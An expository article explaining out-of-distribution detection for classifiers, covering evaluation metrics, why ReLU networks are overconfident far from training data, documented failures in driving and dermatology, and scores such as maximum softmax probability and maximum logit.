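# Out-of-distribution detection for deployed classifiers: maximum softmax probability, ODIN, energy scores and ReAct

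## What out-of-distribution detection is and how a detector is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs that differ in kind from its training data. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which can answer only with a class from a fixed list. A network trained to tell cars from trucks returns "car" or "truck" for every picture, including a picture of a dog. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the network may give this wrong answer confidently if the features that separate trucks from cars happen to match something in the dog. An OOD detector computes a score for each input and sets aside those that score too low.

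The same thing happens in settings where a wrong label does more harm. A model that recognises certain skin lesions will, once in a clinic, encounter other skin conditions and skin with no lesion (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023, *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*). A driving system encounters objects that were not in its training data, and should then warn the driver and hand over control (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*). Statisticians have studied outliers for many decades, but work on this problem in deep learning grew quickly only after *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a detector that needs just the classifier's output probabilities, and hundreds of papers have followed.

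### From an image to a score

A classifier network turns an image into a prediction in stages. Its layers convert the pixels into successive vectors of numbers, and the last vector before the final layer holds the penultimate activations, also known as features. Call this vector h. The final layer takes one weighted sum of h for each class, and the result for class k is that class's logit, z_k. Logits can be any size and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

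p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

where K is the number of classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest value, and users commonly read the values as class probabilities. Because they always sum to 1 over the known classes, softmax leaves no share for "none of these".

A detector adds a score S(x) and a threshold λ. It accepts input x if S(x) is at least λ and flags it otherwise, so a higher score means a more familiar input. Many papers use the opposite sign and call the result an "OOD score". The best-known scores are post-hoc methods, which work on a trained classifier without retraining it. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the largest p_k. ODIN also uses the largest probability, but adjusts the softmax and the input first. The energy score combines all the logits into one number, and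 ReAct caps large activations before computing the logits. Another family of scores measures how far h is from the features of the training data, without using the logits.

All of these scores depend on the information the network retains about the image. The logits are a function of the activations h, so two images with the same activations have the same logits. Li and colleagues conclude that scores based on logits and scores based on features both fail where the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

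### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD inputs come from a different one. How different it has to be is a harder matter. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one. It concerns distributions over pairs of an input x and its label y. A distribution is OOD relative to the ID distribution if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region of such pairs with two properties:

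- the OOD distribution gives the region a probability greater than δ;
- the ID distribution gives the region a probability smaller than ε, for every ε above 0.

Since a probability smaller than every positive number is zero, the definition requires regions with probability zero under the ID distribution and probability as close to 1 as one likes under the OOD distribution. In measure theory, two such distributions are called mutually singular. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dataset of animals, where a car image with the label "car" has density zero.

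This definition is strict enough to exclude a stream of images that is half new classes and half ordinary ID images, since no region with zero ID probability can hold more than half of the stream. It is also loose enough to include a photograph of a dog blurred more heavily than anything the ID distribution can produce, although "dog" is still the right label. For classification, Zhang and colleagues count an image as ID if its true class is on the classifier's list and OOD if it is not, so they still count the blurred dog as ID.

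The blurred dog is a case of covariate shift, a change in how inputs look (noise, style, camera) that leaves the correct label unchanged. Semantic shift introduces new classes, so none of the available labels is correct. Detecting semantic shift is the mainstream task, but researchers disagree about what a detector should do with covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues want it to accept such images. They argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not mark a blurry dog as unknown, and that every needless flag discards a prediction that may have been correct. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as medical imaging, where a cautious operator may want the model to refuse any input that departs from the training data, whatever its label.

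Covariate shift also has no obvious starting point. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of a ten-class classifier in steps. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the classifier was still right about four times in five, and we can't tell from its accuracy whether those images were out of distribution. The boundary is clearer for new classes, although a picture of a dog may be so corrupted that it no longer counts as one.

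Within semantic shift, researchers separate near-OOD inputs, which are hard to tell from the known classes, from far-OOD inputs, which are easy. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* with a classifier of apes and bears, for which a meerkat is near and a house number is far. They object to the word "near" because a known animal in unfamiliar conditions is nearer still, and OOD tests mostly leave it out. Zhang and colleagues sort test sets into near and far by content when the classifier has few classes. They found this impractical with a thousand varied classes, so they sorted those test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The finding that near-OOD is harder on that larger benchmark is therefore partly a result of how the test sets were sorted.

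### How it differs from related tasks

**Misclassification detection** is the task of identifying when the classifier's answer is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated it as a separate problem from OOD detection, though they used the same score for both. The problems differ because a classifier can mislabel an ordinary ID image, and it can correctly label an OOD one, such as a brightened image. Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should catch inputs outside the model's scope, which is the set of inputs it gets right, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for this. A model cannot correctly label an OOD input from a new class, because it has no label for that class. It can still make errors on ID images, and the usual OOD test penalizes a detector for catching them. If the ape-and-bear classifier labels an ordinary ape as a bear, flagging the image counts as a mistake because the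 image is ID. Jaeger and colleagues argue that most OOD papers state the goal of catching the classifier's failures but measure something else.

Anomaly detection needs no classifier. It treats all normal data as one group, even if the data contains several classes, and looks for departures from it, such as a scratched part on an assembly line. Li and colleagues observe that an anomaly may also be a rare draw from the training distribution, in which case there has been no shift. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) adds that anomaly detection tolerates some unlabeled anomalies in the training data, whereas the other fields assume clean data. Outlier detection has no separate training stage and looks for outliers within a single dataset. Open-set recognition is the most similar to OOD detection, since it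 must also classify known classes and reject unknown ones. The two differ mainly in how they are tested. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset's classes into known and unknown, while OOD researchers take the unknown examples from other datasets. Usage of these terms varies, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "OOD" as an umbrella term for all of these fields.

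A classifier has good **calibration** if its confidence matches its observed accuracy, so that predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, and Jaeger and colleagues stress that either property can exist without the other. A classifier that is right on 90% of inputs and reports a confidence of 0.9 for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out bad inputs. Halving every score would ruin a classifier's calibration without changing the ranking. Calibration is also usually defined only on ID data. Yang and colleagues note that ODIN's score, built to widen the gap between ID and OOD inputs, may no longer be meaningful as a measure of confidence.

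### FPR95 and AUROC

To test a detector, researchers compare its scores on a set of ID inputs and a set of OOD inputs. Suppose there are 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs. Three of the ID inputs score 2, 4 and 5, and the other 17 score above 8. The OOD inputs score 1, 3, 4.5, 6 and 7. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that accepts every input is right on 20 of the 25. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this reason for preferring other measures.

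FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. In the example, 95% of the 20 ID inputs is 19, so the threshold is 4, and only the ID input that scored 2 falls below it. Three of the five OOD inputs (4.5, 6 and 7) score above the threshold, so FPR95 is 60%.

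AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies over all its values. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector reaches 100%. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of ID and OOD inputs. Each of the seventeen high-scoring ID inputs outscores all five OOD inputs, which accounts for 85 pairs. The ID input at 5 outscores three OOD inputs, the one at 4 outscores two and the one at 2 outscores one. The ID input therefore scores higher in 91 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 91%.

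A detector can thus have a good AUROC and still accept most OOD inputs. AUROC averages over every threshold, while FPR95 uses a single threshold, which the few lowest-scoring ID inputs pull down. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN on a classifier of ten everyday classes, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs. AUROC was 89.9%, but at the threshold that kept 95% of ID images, the detector missed 50.9% of the house numbers.

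Zhang and colleagues also define the aim of detection formally as minimising "open space risk", which is the accepted share of the OOD distribution divided by the sum of the accepted shares of the OOD and ID distributions. At the threshold of 4, this is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or about 39%. The measure is of limited use alone, because a detector could reach zero risk by accepting one ID input and rejecting everything else. They note that researchers report AUROC more often in practice.

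FPR95 depends on whether ID or OOD is the positive class, and papers differ on this. The definition above treats ID as positive, and so do all FPR95 figures below. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN, uses the same convention. The text of *OpenOOD v1.5* calls OOD the positive class. The threshold is then set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. With only five OOD inputs, catching 95% means catching all five, so the threshold must lie above 7. Three of the 20 ID inputs fall below it, so the same 25 scores give an FPR95 of 15% instead of 60%.

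Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warned in 2023 that the two figures are different metrics under one name. Papers still differ in what they report. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD inputs accepted as ID, and *MorphSNN* (2026) counts ID inputs flagged as OOD. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) treats OOD as positive but reports the share of OOD inputs caught when 5% of ID inputs are wrongly flagged as OOD. In the example, that share is 40%, which is 100% minus the FPR95 of 60%.

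AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as positive. Swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged, so the example gives 91% either way. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on that choice, and also on the mix of ID and OOD inputs. In the example, a random detector would get an AUPR of about 80% with ID as positive and about 20% with OOD as positive. The term "detection error" is also ambiguous. The ODIN paper measures it at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* takes the lowest error over all thresholds. With equal weight on ID and OOD inputs, the example gives 32.5% by the first method and 7.5% by the second.

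Treating ID as the positive class also lets the builder of a classifier set the threshold using only ID data, which they already have. A threshold set to catch 95% of OOD inputs requires a sample of those inputs and changes with the sample.

### Five inputs for comparing the scores

A small invented network makes it possible to compare the scores by hand. Its final layer receives four activations and outputs three logits, by the rule

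z_k = 2h_k + h_4, for k = 1, 2, 3.

Each of the first three activations supports one class. The fourth raises all three logits by the same amount, as a feature common to every known class would. Input A is familiar and belongs to class 1. The other four inputs are novel, and an ideal detector would flag all four.

| Input | Description | Activations (h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4) | Logits (z_1, z_2, z_3) |
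|---|---|---|---|
| A | familiar | (3, 0.5, 0, 2.5) | (8.5, 3.5, 2.5) |
| B | novel, one outsized activation | (5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | (10, 1, 1) |
| C | novel, weakly activated | (3, 0.5, 0, 0) | (6, 1, 0) |
| D | novel, ambiguous between two classes | (2.8, 2.8, 0, 2.5) | (8.1, 8.1, 2.5) |
| E | novel, same activations as A | (3, 0.5, 0, 2.5) | (8.5, 3.5, 2.5) |

The classifier assigns A, B, C and E to class 1, and D is a tie between classes 1 and 2. Input C is A without the shared fourth activation. Input E stands for a new kind of object, such as a dog shown to a car-and-truck classifier, that happens to produce the same activations as A. The numbers are invented to show which differences between inputs affect each score. They don't show how common each kind of input is.

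## Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs, and why that is dangerous

Softmax assigns no probability to "none of these", but an even split among the known classes, such as 10% each for ten classes, would still indicate doubt. However, an even split requires equal logits, and ordinary training does nothing to equalise the logits of unfamiliar images, because the training loss covers only images of known classes.

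Small differences between logits produce very uneven probabilities, because the ratio of two class probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class 73%, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but multiplying the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0 by five raises the top class from 67% to 99.3%.

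Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the effect in 2016 on a small network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. When they fed it random Gaussian noise, the largest class probability averaged 91%, compared with 86% on real digits that the network got wrong. The noise still tended to score lower than digits overall, with an AUROC of 90%, so the probability was usable for ranking inputs even though it was a poor measure of certainty.

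The 91% is specific to that network and that noise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested a different MNIST network on blurred noise and found an average confidence of 46%. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes, averaged 82.5% on similar noise.

### The theorem about distant inputs

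Hein and colleagues also proved that many networks assign a probability close to 1 to a single class for nearly any input that is scaled up far enough. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. These networks may also contain convolutions, residual connections and pooling. The proof has three steps.

1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, only weighted sums remain, so the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant: z = Vx + a. The matrix V has one row, v_k, for each class. Inputs with the same pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and a finite network has finitely many such regions.
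2. Multiply an input x by a growing factor t. The point tx moves outward along a straight line. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is t(v_k − v_j)·x + a_k − a_j. Let k be the class with the largest v_k·x. Its lead over every other class then grows in proportion to t, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

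The last step requires a single leading class, so the theorem assumes that no two rows of V are identical in any region. Ties then occur only for a negligible set of inputs. Hein and colleagues consider the assumption very weak, and if it fails in one region, the guarantee is lost only for inputs there.

A classifier with two classes and a single number x as its input illustrates the steps. Its two hidden units are h_1 = max(0, x) and h_2 = max(0, x − 2), and its logits are z_1 = h_1 and z_2 = 3h_2. The training examples of class 1 lie near x = 2, and those of class 2 lie near x = 4.

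| x | z_1 | z_2 | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | class 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | tie | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | class 2 | 88% |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | class 2 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | class 2 | 99.9999% |

Above x = 2 both units are on, and the logit for class 2 minus the logit for class 1 is 2x − 6. The classifier is far more confident at x = 10, where there is no training data, than at either group of training examples. If z_2 were h_2 instead of 3h_2, both logits would rise at the same rate and confidence would stay at 88% as x grew. The rows of V would then be identical, so the condition would fail. It also fails below zero, where both units are off, both logits are 0 and confidence stays at 50%.

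Dividing the logits by a constant only delays the effect, since the gap between them still grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not help either, because the predictions on these inputs have high confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that the architecture has to change.

They prove that an older design, the radial basis function (RBF) network, behaves in the opposite way. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to one training example. Far from all the examples every term fades to zero, the logits become equal and the probabilities approach 1/K. The probabilities are within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

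r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With γ = 1, A = 10 and two classes, every input more than about 2.2 units from the training data gets a confidence between 45% and 55%. Hein and colleagues left it as an open problem to find a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks.

### What the theorem leaves unexplained

Pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so an image multiplied by a large factor is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to inputs confined to this range, and they tested how much of the effect remained. They multiplied images of uniform noise until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled images back into the range. On each of four datasets, at least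 98.7% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. The clipped images are valid but strange, because clipping after scaling by 8.1 sets nearly nine in ten pixel values to the maximum.

The same CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 80% on photographs of house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred other classes. These photographs have pixel values in the same range as the training images, and a result about the limit of infinite scaling does not determine the classifier's confidence on them. More likely causes are that new objects share visual features with known ones, and that batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations, uses statistics from training images that do not fit the new ones.

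The theorem also does not apply to some networks. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, which rescales each input's activations by their own statistics, keeps the logits within fixed bounds. Batch normalisation does not, because its statistics come from the training set. Fixed bounds prevent confidence from tending to 1 but still allow it to be very high, since a logit gap of 10 is enough for 99.995%.

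### Two proposed remedies

Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to be unsure about noise. Half of each training batch consisted of ordinary labelled images and half of blurred noise, with a penalty for high confidence on the noise. A stronger version first searched the neighbourhood of each noise image, changing any pixel value by up to 0.3, for the variant on which the classifier was most confident, and then penalised that variant. Neither version made the CIFAR-10 classifier less accurate. Its average confidence changed as follows:

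| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Worst-case noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Worst-case training also helped on images of house numbers, cutting FPR95 from 78.3% to 11.8%. It did not help on CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training data, and FPR95 stayed at about 71%. Evidently, a classifier can learn to be unsure about noise and still be just as confident about a new kind of animal.

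The retrained classifiers are still ReLU networks, so the theorem still holds. Worst-case training raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

Another approach is to add an extra class for "none of these" and train it on unrelated images. The theorem still applies if this is the only change, because the extra logit grows linearly like the others and a known class's logit may grow faster. In PreLoad, a method by Rashid and colleagues, the extra logit is instead a sum of squared activations with positive weights, plus a constant. This logit eventually exceeds that of every known class if the activations grow without limit, and the gaps between logits stay bounded if the activations do. The probability of a known class therefore cannot tend to 1 in either case.

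In the two-class example, suppose an extra "none of these" class has the logit 0.5(h_1² + h_2²) − 10. This logit is −8 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 4, too low to affect the predictions. At x = 6 it is 16, above class 2's logit of 12, so the classifier predicts "none of these".

Rashid and colleagues tested this on noise multiplied by 10,000. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 of 100%, and PreLoad had 0%. An ordinary extra class averaged 20% over five runs with an error bar of 20 points, which would result if one run failed completely and four succeeded. On six more realistic test sets, two of which were still noise, the averages were 51.1% for the standard classifier, 5.7% for the ordinary extra class and 6.0% for PreLoad. Both extra-class methods had trained on 300,000 unrelated images, which appears to account for nearly all of the improvement on realistic inputs. Squaring the activations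 fixes the behaviour on inputs very far from the training data, which is mostly a separate problem from recognising a photograph of something new.

### The argument from silent failure

A classifier that cannot recognise an image still returns a label and a probability in the usual format. Nothing marks the result as a failure, whereas a program usually stops with an error message when it cannot read a file. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the classifier's behaviour as failing silently.

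Misplaced confidence is dangerous because the probability is the obvious thing for other software, or a person, to use when deciding whether to act on the label. A clinic might accept diagnoses with a confidence above 90% and send the rest to a doctor. This safeguard catches errors only when the classifier is unsure. If the classifier gives an unfamiliar skin condition the wrong label with 95% confidence, the clinic accepts the diagnosis, and the doctor who might have caught the error never sees the case.

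This argument assumes that confidence controls what happens next and that there is no independent check. It is much weaker where a doctor reviews every image or a second sensor can overrule the first. Raising the confidence threshold from 90% to 99% would catch some errors, but it would also send more correct diagnoses for review.

### Documented cases

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's self-driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds before the crash from the car's data.

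The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next 4.4 seconds the classification switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other", the category for unknown objects, but never to pedestrian. With each switch the system discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the neighbouring lane. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do out of concern about false alarms, and did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

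The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

The case clearly shows a perception failure without a timely warning, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar input. In its findings, the NTSB did not attribute the misclassification to a gap in the training data. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing away from crosswalks. The system also had a label for unknown objects and used it several times, but this gave no protection because the software treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

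A more recent investigation concerns a possible failure of the warning system in Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD relies on cameras and is meant to detect when they cannot see properly and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

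The regulator escalated the case in March 2026, and S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* put its scope at 3.2 million vehicles. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) noted that drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired the system. The investigation was still open then, and the defect was still an allegation. Glare and fog are also covariate shift at most, since a car seen through fog is still a car. The regulator describes these conditions as common, so FSD may well have been trained on examples of them.

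Dermatology provides more direct evidence about new classes. A 2019 competition in skin-lesion diagnosis supplied 25,331 training images in eight diagnostic categories. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, about a quarter, belonged to an "unknown" category absent from training. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 25 best algorithms wrongly labelled 47.1% of the images from untrained categories as malignant, and concludes that using such systems in clinics would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. The algorithms worked on stored images, so no patient was harmed, and the 47.1% figure measures how often they were wrong, not how confident they were.

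Earlier studies had found AI systems more accurate than expert dermatologists, but Combalia and colleagues objected that those studies had not adequately tested the systems on images from categories missing from the training data. Some later work has the same gap. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a system for the same eight categories that was evaluated on the same test set without any of the "unknown" images. The system's accuracy on the remaining 6,191 images does not show how it would label the excluded quarter of the test set.

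## Maximum softmax probability

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the classifier's own confidence as the score. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016, in the paper that Salehi and colleagues credit with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". In terms of the softmax probabilities p_k, the score of an input x is

S(x) = max_k p_k.

The threshold is the only setting to choose, and the method needs no examples of OOD inputs.

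MSP requires only that confidence tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID ones, even if the confidence values themselves are inaccurate. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two.

### Why confidence tends to fall

Ordinary training does nothing to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so it is surprising that the assumption holds as often as it does. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give two reasons, which are easiest to see if each logit is written (leaving out any constant term) as

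z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k,

where w_k is the vector of final-layer weights for class k, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and θ_k is the angle between w_k and the activations h. A trained network responds to the features that distinguish its known classes. A new object usually has fewer of them, so h is shorter and all the gaps between logits shrink. It may also have them in an unusual combination, so that h points somewhere between the weight vectors and no class gets a large lead.

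The second effect depends on how the weight vectors are arranged. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three classes of digits, with the final-layer weights either frozen in various positions or left free to train, and used pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs. Every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy on the digits, but AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spread or free to train. The weights of ordinary trained networks are spread roughly evenly.

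These are only tendencies. MSP flags inputs that lie closer to a boundary between classes than nearly all familiar inputs do, so an input unlike any training example passes if it lands well inside one class's region.

### The original experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the score on images, text and speech. The table shows some of their results, with the average confidence on the OOD inputs in the last column.

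| Classifier trained on | OOD inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST digits | Other handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST digits | Typeface characters (notMNIST) | 85% | 92% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 withheld topics | 75% | 65% |
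| Newswire, parts of speech | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire, parts of speech | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |
| English speech | The same speech with street noise | 100% | 52% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

The digit classifier's average confidence was 92% on typeface characters, about the same as on random noise, but MSP still ranked a digit above a typeface character 85% of the time.

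The weblog result of 61% is close to chance. The classifier was a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech, so the detector had to judge single words in context. Most words in a blog post are ordinary English used in the ordinary way. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that weblogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and they marked these examples as unusually close to the training data. Unlike the test on CIFAR-10 and scenes, this one involves covariate shift, because a noun in a blog is still a noun and the tagger has a correct label available. The test treats every blog word as OOD, so it counts accepting one as a mistake even when the tagger labels it correctly and accepting it does no harm. This partly explains the low score.

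In the speech tests, background noise more than doubled the first recogniser's errors, and MSP detected the noisy recordings almost perfectly. Hendrycks and Gimpel then tried a second network that was much less affected by noise, mislabelling 29.7% of sound frames in the clean test set and 30.4% in distorted speech. For this network, MSP's average AUROC was only 80%, while an extra module trained to recognise artificially distorted speech reached 97%. MSP evidently responds to disruption of the classifier's predictions, so it has trouble detecting changes in the input that barely affect them.

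### Only the gaps between logits count

Let m be the predicted class. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_m) gives

S(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠m} exp(−(z_m − z_j))).

The logits now appear only as differences, so adding a constant to all of them leaves the score unchanged. Here are the results for the five inputs to the invented network, along with two variants of MSP:

| Input | Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit |
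|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | (8.5, 3.5, 2.5) | 0.991 | 0.057 | 8.5 |
| B, one outsized activation | (10, 1, 1) | 0.9998 | 0.002 | 10 |
| C, weakly activated | (6, 1, 0) | 0.991 | 0.057 | 6 |
| D, ambiguous | (8.1, 8.1, 2.5) | 0.499 | 0.705 | 8.1 |
| E, same activations as A | (8.5, 3.5, 2.5) | 0.991 | 0.057 | 8.5 |

MSP detects D, whose probability is split between two classes. It can't separate C from A, because C's missing fourth activation lowers all three logits by 2.5, and the softmax cancels any shift shared by all the logits. A single very large activation in B puts its top logit 9 above the other two, so MSP ranks B as the most familiar of the five inputs. E has the same logits as A, so it gets the same score.

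MSP can detect weak activations. Halving all four of A's activations would halve the gaps between its logits and cut the score from 0.991 to 0.88, which is the effect Pearce and colleagues describe. But MSP misses a weakness confined to activations that support every class equally.

Shin and Kim (2026) note in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that, in a classifier with 768 features, a small change to the features in any of 767 independent directions leaves MSP unchanged, to a first approximation. The same count applies to any smooth score that reduces the features to one number, so it is not in itself an argument against MSP, but the directions differ from score to score.

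### Entropy, maximum logit and temperature

**Entropy** depends on all the class probabilities, not just the largest. It is H = −Σ p_k log p_k, and a higher value means a less certain classifier, so a detector uses −H as its score. With two classes, −H ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. With three, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MSP but entropies of 0.69 and 1.04. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither entropy nor MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a nearly equivalent measure and found its results highly correlated with those of MSP.

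**Maximum logit** skips the softmax and uses the largest logit, max_k z_k, as the score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) for classifiers with hundreds of similar classes. Such a classifier may split the probability between two similar dog breeds, which makes MSP low even for an ordinary picture of a dog. The largest logit can stay high because it doesn't depend on how close the second-largest logit is.

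Their results broadly fit this explanation. Average AUROC rose from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, it rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%. But much of the gain on Places365 came from synthetic images. AUROC rose from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of 69 new kinds of scene.

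In the invented network, maximum logit separates C (6) from A (8.5) because the constant no longer cancels. But it also gives D, a novel input, a score of 8.1, which makes D look almost as familiar as A. That score would be right if D were a known dog of uncertain breed. B still ranks as the most familiar.

Other scores do not always outperform softmax scores. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that maximum concept matching, a softmax score with an adjustable temperature, generally separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs better than maximum logit, and attributes this to maximum concept matching's use of all the logits. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, argue that the choice of score depends on the geometry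 of the features a classifier has learned.

**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. It is usually used for calibration, with T fitted on labelled ID data, and a T above 1 lowers confidence. With three or more classes, it can also change how MSP ranks inputs. For example, logits of (10, 9, 0) give an MSP of 0.731 and logits of (10, 8, 8) give 0.787, but at T = 2 the order reverses, with scores of 0.620 and 0.576. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes the ranking as unchanged, which is exactly true only for two classes. Mild scaling seems to matter little in practice. On CIFAR-100, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but did not help in choosing which predictions to accept.

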